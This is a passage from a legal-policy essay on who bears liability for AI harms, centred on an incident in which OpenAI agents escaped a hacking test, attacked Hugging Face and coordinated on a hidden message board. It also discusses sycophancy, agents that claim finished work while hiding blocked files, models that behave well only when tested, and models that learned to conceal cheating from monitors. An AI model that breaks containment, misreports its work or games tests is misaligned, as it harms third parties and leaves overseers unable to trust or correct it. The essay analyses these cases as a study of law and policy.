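But the main offenses require someone to have accessed a computer intentionally or knowingly. OpenAI's staff did not intend to attack Hugging Face and did not know about the attack for several days. The agents' written reasoning looks like knowledge, but courts have not treated a model as a person with a guilty mind, and it is unclear whether they would attribute its reasoning to the company. Ayres and Balkin argue more generally that when liability depends on intention, a company that uses software without intentions may escape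 it. The federal statute also bars civil suits under it for negligent software design, so a victim can't instead use it to sue OpenAI for building its sandbox badly.

LASST faces the same problem because California's anti-hacking law applies to people who act "knowingly." That law gives the right to sue to the owner of the computer or data, so LASST brings its claim under the Unfair Competition Law instead. It also cites AB 316, a California statute that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, including knowledge.

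An intent requirement also gives engineers little guidance on what to build. A company can avoid liability under it by not wanting its agents to hack anyone, whether its containment is excellent or nonexistent. The requirement may even give companies a reason to learn less about their agents, since knowing about earlier break-outs would make the next one look less like an accident.

On September 30 a bipartisan group of senators proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that it would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents. Such a law's effect would depend largely on the state of mind it required. If prosecutors had to prove intent, the law would add little to existing law. A rule that combined the federal statute's broad definition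 of loss with negligence law's standard of care would have covered Hugging Face well.

### Three other failures

**Sycophancy that feeds a delusion.** A sycophantic model flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. If a user comes to believe that his mother is plotting against him and kills her, as Stein-Erik Soelberg did, product liability and negligence can both apply. A user who has equally delusional conversations but only spends his savings on a worthless invention has little chance of recovering anything in tort, even though the model has failed in the same way.

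A developer worried only about tort claims could therefore add a detector for talk of violence and leave the flattery alone. Consumer protection law is better suited to addressing the flattery itself. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and builds dependency. A state can argue this without tracing each user's injury.

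**An agent may not report what blocked its work.** In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. Suppose a company asks an agent to check 40 supplier contracts, and the agent can't open three of them but reports that it has finished. If one of the three contains an expensive clause, the company loses only money. Negligence and product liability will seldom cover purely financial loss, and the company's contract with the developer may limit what it can recover. If the missing file were instead a hospital patient's blood test, and the patient were injured as a result, the injury would support an ordinary negligence claim.

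A deception claim would depend on what OpenAI had told its customers about reliability. Publishing the weakness makes such a claim harder to make, so in this case consumer protection law gives the company a reason to disclose. Customers also have a direct reason to demand a fix. OpenAI says added instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions.

**A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test** may have hurt nobody. The danger is that the developer's safety results reveal little about how the model behaves when it is not being observed. Copyright, privacy, product liability and negligence law do not address this danger before an accident.

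Consumer protection law might reach a model that behaves well only during tests, if the developer advertises the test results. In 2016 the FTC sued Volkswagen for promoting "clean" diesel cars whose software reduced emissions properly only during official tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a deception claim doesn't require intent, so it could also cover a model that learned to recognize tests without anyone wanting it to. A developer that had evidence of the problem and still advertised its model's good behavior would lack a reasonable basis for that advertising. It could avoid liability without changing the model, either by publishing the evidence or by deleting the advertisement.

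### Four reasons a failure escapes liability

| Reason | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| No injury yet | A model that behaves well only in tests | State enforcement, mandatory testing |
| No recognized type of loss | The cost of cleaning up after a break-in | A wider duty of care |
| No identifiable plaintiff | A victim who can't tell whose agents attacked | Mandatory disclosure of incidents |
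| Harm too large to pay for | An attack that disables a power grid | Compulsory insurance, regulation before an accident |

Lawmakers need to know which reason applies, because a remedy for one often does nothing about another. Tripling damages doesn't help if the victim can't find out whom to sue. Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care would help Hugging Face recover its costs, but it would not make a developer fix a model that has only misbehaved inside the company. Compulsory insurance provides money after a disaster, but an insurer that expects no successful claims has little reason to demand better containment.

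The Hugging Face case nearly had no identifiable defendant. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on July 20, after an alert about something else. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible. Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident.

Several reasons can apply at once. Constantin reports that LASST's complaint lists a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The attack came to light only after July. Until then, anyone it harmed may not have known whom to sue, and their losses may have been purely financial. Intervening would have been easiest in May, but none of the five doctrines gave outsiders much power to make OpenAI intervene then.

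### Autonomous conduct in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The new state statutes on catastrophic risk are unusual in naming this kind of behavior. To count as catastrophic under California's SB 53, a risk must meet the statute's threshold of over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
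- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, follows this definition closely. Because the definition compares a model's conduct with human crimes, nobody has to decide what the model or its developer meant to do. The California definition also covers a developer's own use of a model, so a company can't ignore a risk just because it hasn't released the model. Developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summaries to the state.

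The Hugging Face incident fits two items on the list, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. But the harm was far below the threshold. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth that the laws "have made the bar so high" that companies will report only the most serious incidents. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, said that the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose this one.

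SB 53 has a few reporting triggers that do not depend on mass harm. One applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A regulator could argue that a hidden message board qualifies. OpenAI could answer that the agents were not hiding anything from their developer, since they wrote openly about the "swarm" in reasoning that OpenAI could read.

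European law may have a similar gap, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model at all. The two American statutes let states punish a developer that breaks its promises about catastrophic risk, but they don't let a victim sue and provide no compensation for a company in Hugging Face's position.

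### Can liability for small failures prevent large ones?

Supporters of liability can reply that courts don't need to reach every dangerous failure directly. A model that cheats on a customer's task and a model that hacks a power station may share an underlying fault. If developers have to pay damages for the cheating, they may fix the fault and so help prevent the hacking too.

OpenAI's account of the incident offers some support. After the break-in, the company tested how often a model would compromise computer systems during the same hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also found that the automatic reviewer of agents' actions it uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. It had built these protections for customers, and they would probably have worked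 against a much more serious failure.

Safeguards around a model, such as monitoring, protect only the settings in which the developer uses them, and liability gives the developer the strongest reason to use them where customers can sue. Suppose that monitoring customers' agents costs $20 million a year and saves $30 million in legal claims. Extending the monitoring to internal tests costs another $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.25%. That reduction is worth $50 million a year to society. But if the developer has only a 10% chance of being held liable for such a disaster, the reduction is worth $5 million a year to the developer, even if it could pay the damages in full. Because this is less than the $20 million cost, the developer will monitor its customers' agents but not its internal tests.

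Changes to the model itself are more likely to carry over. An agent that tells a customer about a missing file and an agent that reports an impossible test question do much the same thing, and OpenAI is now training its models to recognize broken tasks and stop safely. The agents on the message board were mostly stuck on tasks that no model had solved. If they had learned to give up honestly, many of them might never have looked for a way out. Suppose this training costs $25 million and also prevents $30 million in customer claims. The developer would pay for the training to avoid those claims, and the risk of disaster would fall at no extra cost.

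Training against the failures plaintiffs can see may not prevent more dangerous ones, for two reasons. First, the training may not carry over to other circumstances. A model that admits failure in office work may still cheat during a hacking test that demands persistence. Second, the training may remove the visible signs of a fault without removing the fault. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it could learn to keep cheating and stop writing about it. A company that trains mainly against what plaintiffs can see might get the same result, and its monitors would then be worse at catching the dangerous failures.

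Many of the safeguards that lawsuits encourage have no plausible effect on large failures. A filter for song lyrics, a blocklist of names and an age check would have done nothing to stop agents from attacking Hugging Face. The argument that lawsuits over small failures help prevent large ones is strongest for claims over agents that lie about their work, exceed their instructions or use other people's accounts, because those are small versions of what happened in July. But most of these claims are for lost money, which negligence and product liability law seldom compensate.

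## How early court choices limit later ones

The best-known lawsuits against AI developers concern copied books, suicides and false claims about safety. Lawsuits mainly about agents that break into other companies' computers began only in September 2026. If early cases shape later ones, the order in which these cases arose could affect what developers build for years.

Path dependence means that early choices make later alternatives costlier, so that the order of events affects the outcome. Oona Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), applies the idea to the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. Lower courts must follow higher ones, and judges also give weight to decisions that don't bind them. Hathaway describes three ways in which this ties the law to its past:

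- Each decision makes a similar decision more likely next time (increasing returns).
- Change comes in bursts, and each burst starts from the rules already in place (evolution).
- When judges consider competing options one after another, the order can determine which option wins (sequencing).

A rule may also last simply because it works. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, imagine an early driver who keeps left, perhaps to avoid a puddle. Other drivers follow because matching him is safer, until everyone drives on the left, although most would have preferred the right. Any country would eventually have made everyone drive on the same side, but which side it was depended on what the first driver happened to do.

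The comparable test for a legal rule is whether courts would have reached it if the cases had come in a different order. The rule that companies must warn customers about known dangers would probably pass. But a judge whose first chatbot case concerned bad tax advice could easily have compared the chatbot to an accountant, so the rule that a chatbot is a product might fail.

Some scholars think common-law rules tend to be efficient, and *Precedential Cascades* says early advocates of this view found striking examples. Critics reply that judges, unlike businesses, are shielded from the consequences of their inefficient decisions. *The Path Dependence of the Law* adds that precedent may make judges less likely to notice changed conditions, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has less to justify. For example, a judge might apply a ruling about an AI chatbot to an AI agent that can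 run a business.

### How a first case could set an industry's priorities

Early AI cases would have a lasting effect on safety if four things were true:

1. The first cases concern harms that are easy to plead, with a known victim, a serious injury and a transcript.
2. Rulings and settlements in those cases give later plaintiffs a template.
3. Developers invest in the safeguards that the template calls for.
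4. Those safeguards become the industry custom by which juries judge later conduct.

The second step is an example of increasing returns. Suppose a state could sue over either teenagers' safety or the careless testing of agents. Each case would cost $10 million to prepare and have a 30% chance of winning $50 million, so each is worth $5 million on average after costs. Then another state wins a case over teenagers' safety. Its complaint, expert reports and evidence cut the cost of a similar suit to $4 million and raise the chance of winning to 50%. That suit is now worth $21 million, while a suit over testing is still worth $5 million. A state that cares about the money will sue over teenagers' safety, even if careless testing is the greater danger.

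The fourth step is weaker than it looks. Courts treat a failure to follow custom as strong evidence of negligence, but a custom about one danger is little evidence of the care another requires. A firm's parental controls, for example, would not persuade jurors that it took reasonable care to stop its AI agent from attacking a hospital. The more likely problem is that no custom develops for the neglected danger, so the hospital cannot cite a standard practice that the firm failed to follow.

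### From Instagram to ChatGPT

AI plaintiffs took much of their approach from lawsuits over social media addiction. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the social media plaintiffs challenged features that the companies had designed, such as infinite scroll and beauty filters. AI plaintiffs were using a similar argument before any jury had accepted it. In *Garcia*, for example, the judge allowed claims about defects in the Character.AI app to proceed in 2025.

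On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman, K.G.M., who had used their platforms as a minor. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. According to Good Morning America, ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, when California requires nine in a civil case. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta under that state's protection laws.

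Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar suits were pending. If 1,000 of them ended the same way, the defendants would owe $6 billion.

In 2023, a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. That early choice helps explain why jurors later judged the companies' conduct. The judge did not ask them whether the platforms were defective products, although Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* that they determined this. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube has questions about whether the company was negligent in the platform's "design or operation" and whether it failed to warn of the danger, but none about a product defect.

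Meta's largest payment came in a separate case, which several states brought under consumer protection and children's privacy law. The trial began on August 18 and ended in a settlement eight days later. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas separately.

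Under the main agreement, teenagers get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. The California Attorney General says only a parent can lift these defaults. Meta says most of the terms last ten years, and it has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt "this new standard" too. It has a commercial reason to want this, because it expects restricted teenagers to move to other apps. If its rivals agree, the settlement's terms will become an industry custom that plaintiffs can cite against other companies.

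Florida sued OpenAI between the verdicts and the settlement. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes that suit as the social media playbook moving to AI. Eight more states sued seven weeks after the settlement, and Bernard and Hendrix find that many of the states' claims resemble those against Meta.

| | Social media cases | State suits against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
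| Design features | Infinite scroll, beauty filters | Flattery, imitation of human emotion |
| Alleged aim | Compulsive use | Engagement and dependency |
| Alleged deception | Meta misled the public about risks to children | OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety |
| Children's data | Collected from under-13s without parental consent | Collected without proper consent or age checks |
| Remedies | Time limits, an overnight block, parental supervision | Changes to ChatGPT and, in Florida and Texas, no ChatGPT for minors |

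Plaintiffs still base claims against chatbot developers on design, although one original reason for doing so, avoiding a Section 230 defense, may not apply. A chatbot's developer produces the text itself, and Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots. Plaintiffs could therefore challenge the model's output and the training that led to it. But lawyers still have a good reason to emphasize design features, because developers may argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. The continued use of the design argument is therefore not clear evidence of path dependence.

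Time limits transfer less well to chatbots. Harm from a social media feed builds up over hours of use, so a two-hour limit addresses it directly, but a chatbot can give a suicidal teenager dangerous advice in five minutes. A developer that copied Meta's settlement would have a safety measure to show a jury, but it would help that teenager more by improving how the model responds to a crisis. The ten-year term would also be awkward for AI, since ChatGPT is only four years old.

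The link between the two sets of cases is limited. OpenAI introduced parental controls, including quiet hours, 11 months before Meta settled, so it can't have copied them from the settlement. The template made it easier to sue OpenAI, but the eight states also used their suits to raise a newer danger, rogue agents, which has no counterpart in the Meta case.

### When a product claim weakens a negligence claim

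A finding under one doctrine can also defeat a claim under another. Robbie Lambert became quadriplegic after the Chevrolet Blazer he was driving rolled over, and he blamed the design of its roof and seat belt. The jurors found no design defect but decided that General Motors had designed the Blazer negligently. They awarded him $15 million, reduced to $7.5 million because he was partly at fault.

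In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), the California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment because the findings on negligence and strict liability contradicted each other. The court wrote that when liability depends on a design defect, "no practical difference exists between negligence and strict liability ..." Lambert's lawyer had argued that General Motors didn't test the roof properly, but the court said this didn't matter without a defect, since a test can't reveal a defect that doesn't exist. The court ordered a new trial rather than ruling for General Motors outright.

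The rule makes sense for a roof. If a better test would have led to a stronger roof at a reasonable cost, the weaker roof was probably defective anyway. The rule works less well for precautions outside the product, such as employees who review alarming conversations. A jury could reasonably find that a chatbot's design was acceptable but that the company was careless in how it ran the service. *Lambert* leaves some room for that finding, because it applies only to negligence claims about design.

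In the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, patients who had taken one of Gilead's HIV drugs said the company had delayed a safer drug to protect its profits. They conceded that the drug they took was not defective. The California Supreme Court ruled against them on August 3, 2026. It called a defect "an essential element" of any products liability claim, including one for negligence, and expressed "substantial doubt" that drug makers have a wider duty in deciding which drugs to develop.

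The court left open whether manufacturers have a wider duty, but held that even if they do, courts should make an exception for decisions about unfinished drugs. It reasoned partly that the safer drug had not yet gone through large clinical trials or won federal approval, so nobody could reliably foresee that a delay would hurt patients.

If a family argued that an AI developer should have released a safer model sooner, the developer would cite *Gilead*. The comparison is imperfect because no federal agency has to approve a chatbot, and a developer can often test a new model against an old one in days. But the court also objected to letting jurors second-guess how a company spends its research money, and that objection would apply to a claim that a developer spent too little on safety research.

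Whether ChatGPT is a product, which the San Francisco court handling the coordinated cases has apparently not yet decided, therefore matters to negligence claims as well:

| | If ChatGPT is a product | If ChatGPT is a service |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a design defect | Available | Unavailable |
| A negligence claim about design | Probably fails if jurors find no defect | Doesn't depend on finding a defect |
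| Evidence of rushed testing | Matters mainly if the product was defective | Can show carelessness directly |

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If it wins that argument, the families will lose their strict liability claims, but their lawyers could still ask jurors about "design or operation," as the lawyers for K.G.M. did. OpenAI would then have more reason to improve its testing and monitoring. If it loses the argument, it will have more reason to add features, such as automatically ending certain conversations, that jurors can compare with a proposed safer design.

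The effect would not extend to every negligence claim. *Gilead* concerned harm from using a company's products, so it should matter less when a thief uses stolen model weights to attack someone, or when an unreleased agent hacks a company. The larger risk in those cases is that judges and lawyers get used to treating AI safety as a matter of product features.

### Settlements and the missing appeals

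Parties usually appeal after a case ends in a judgment, so if they settle first, an appeals court normally doesn't review the trial judge's rulings. Lawyers can still cite those rulings, but no other judge has to follow them.

Settlements have kept appeals courts from reviewing several of the most influential AI decisions. Character.AI settled *Garcia* before an appeals court could consider whether its app was a product and whether its chatbot's output was speech. Anthropic settled *Bartz* before an appeals court could review the rulings on fair use and pirated books. Meta's settlement with the states ended their trial without a verdict. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreed terms on the day the parties filed them, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

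Developers can't wait for appeals that may never come, so they build to comply with existing rulings. After *Bartz*, lawyers told clients to install output filters based on one trial judge's reasoning. A company that faces many suits can influence which questions reach the higher courts by settling the cases it expects to lose and appealing the ones it expects to win. If several developers did this, the binding precedents could favor them more than a typical case would justify.

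Another judge can easily reject a trial ruling. Judge Alsup dismissed the idea of market dilution in *Bartz*, and two days later Judge Chhabria took it seriously in *Kadrey*. Settlements that end cases before appeal may therefore prevent one kind of path dependence, in which an early appeals decision binds every court below it.

The social media cases may still produce appellate precedent. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the settlement does not directly affect the suits by individuals and school districts. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta and YouTube have vowed to appeal the Los Angeles verdict. If they win because the appeals courts find the design argument legally unsound, families suing OpenAI will have to rely more on other arguments. If the appeals courts uphold the verdict, the design argument will be much harder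 to defeat in later cases.

### Why early cases may not matter much

Plaintiffs rarely depend on a single doctrine. The Shamblin family pleaded nine causes of action, and jurors who reject the design claim could still find that OpenAI deceived its users. *Lambert* makes it less useful to plead both product liability and negligence, but it does not affect consumer protection claims.

Courts in different states can also reach different answers. Bernard and Hendrix count nine state courts that will consider many of the same claims against OpenAI, and Texas has since sued. Eight of the nine states coordinated their suits, so the nine are less independent than they seem. A developer that sells one chatbot nationwide may also follow the strictest ruling everywhere, which would give the first strict court great influence.

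Liebowitz and Margolis cite a mildly reassuring study of state statutes on limited liability companies. In it, states tended to adopt similar provisions, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. The study concerned legislatures, though, which can copy the best available version more freely than judges can. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with inferior choices, but they are less confident that law avoids this when it develops from earlier law.

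Legislatures can also overrule courts, but they sometimes reinforce the focus of early lawsuits. Ramakrishnan observes that most new AI liability statutes address harms that plaintiffs have already alleged. California's SB 53 is an exception because it makes developers assess the risk of catastrophes that no plaintiff has yet suffered.

Developers can also reuse what they build for one purpose. The Raines make this point about ChatGPT's copyright blocking, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer for customers' agents could have helped during the Hugging Face incident. Software that monitors agents is much easier to reuse than a list of song lyrics.

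In *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, Sourgens (2016) defends path dependence, arguing that slow development from precedent keeps the law open to new facts and lets a society correct itself step by step. Developers benefit from some stability, because an engineer can't design for a standard that changes with every ruling. But gradual correction is less reassuring when a case takes years and new models arrive every few months.

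Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that a rule is harder to change when more of the law relies on it. Few rules yet depend on whether a chatbot is a product. Courts would find it much harder to change their answer after insurers had written policies around it and legislatures had copied it into statutes.

### What would count as lock-in

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, and only the third involves an avoidable mistake:

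| Degree | Meaning | Hypothetical AI example |
|---|---|---|
| First | The early choice lasts and does no harm | Developers keep a crisis message that works as well as any other |
| Second | The choice proves inferior, but nobody could have known | Developers build age checks that a later technology makes obsolete |
| Third | The choice is inferior and a feasible better one exists | Developers keep a weak detector because a court once approved it |

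Suppose a court praises a developer for a detector that checks each message for signs of suicidal intent, and other companies adopt it. A better detector that reads whole conversations then becomes available. Switching would cost $10 million once and prevent an extra $12 million of harm a year, with the same running costs. The developer expects the better detector to save it $3 million a year in claims, but its lawyers estimate that abandoning the approved method would add $4 million a year in legal risk, so it keeps the weaker one. It could run both, but the second detector would cost $5 million a year to operate and save only $3 million in claims. This would be real lock-in, because society would gain from either change.

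No known case in AI yet shows this kind of lock-in. Copyright filters are one candidate, since American courts have rewarded them more than changes to the model. But companies had filters before those rulings, and they may need them anyway because removing duplicates from the training data does not eliminate memorization. To show lock-in, one would need to find a developer that rejected an affordable way to reduce memorization because its filter already satisfied the courts.

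The Hugging Face incident comes closer in one respect, because OpenAI clearly had a better choice available. It already had monitoring that could have detected the agents, but it left that monitoring off during the test. However, nothing in the public record connects this decision to an early court ruling, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring within months without waiting for a judgment.

Internal documents could supply the missing evidence. One example would be a memo in which lawyers advised a company to spend its safety budget on protecting teenagers because "that is what the cases are about." The evidence would be stronger if engineers had asked for the same money to contain AI agents, and stronger still if the company refused them again after learning that the containment was inadequate and affordable to fix.
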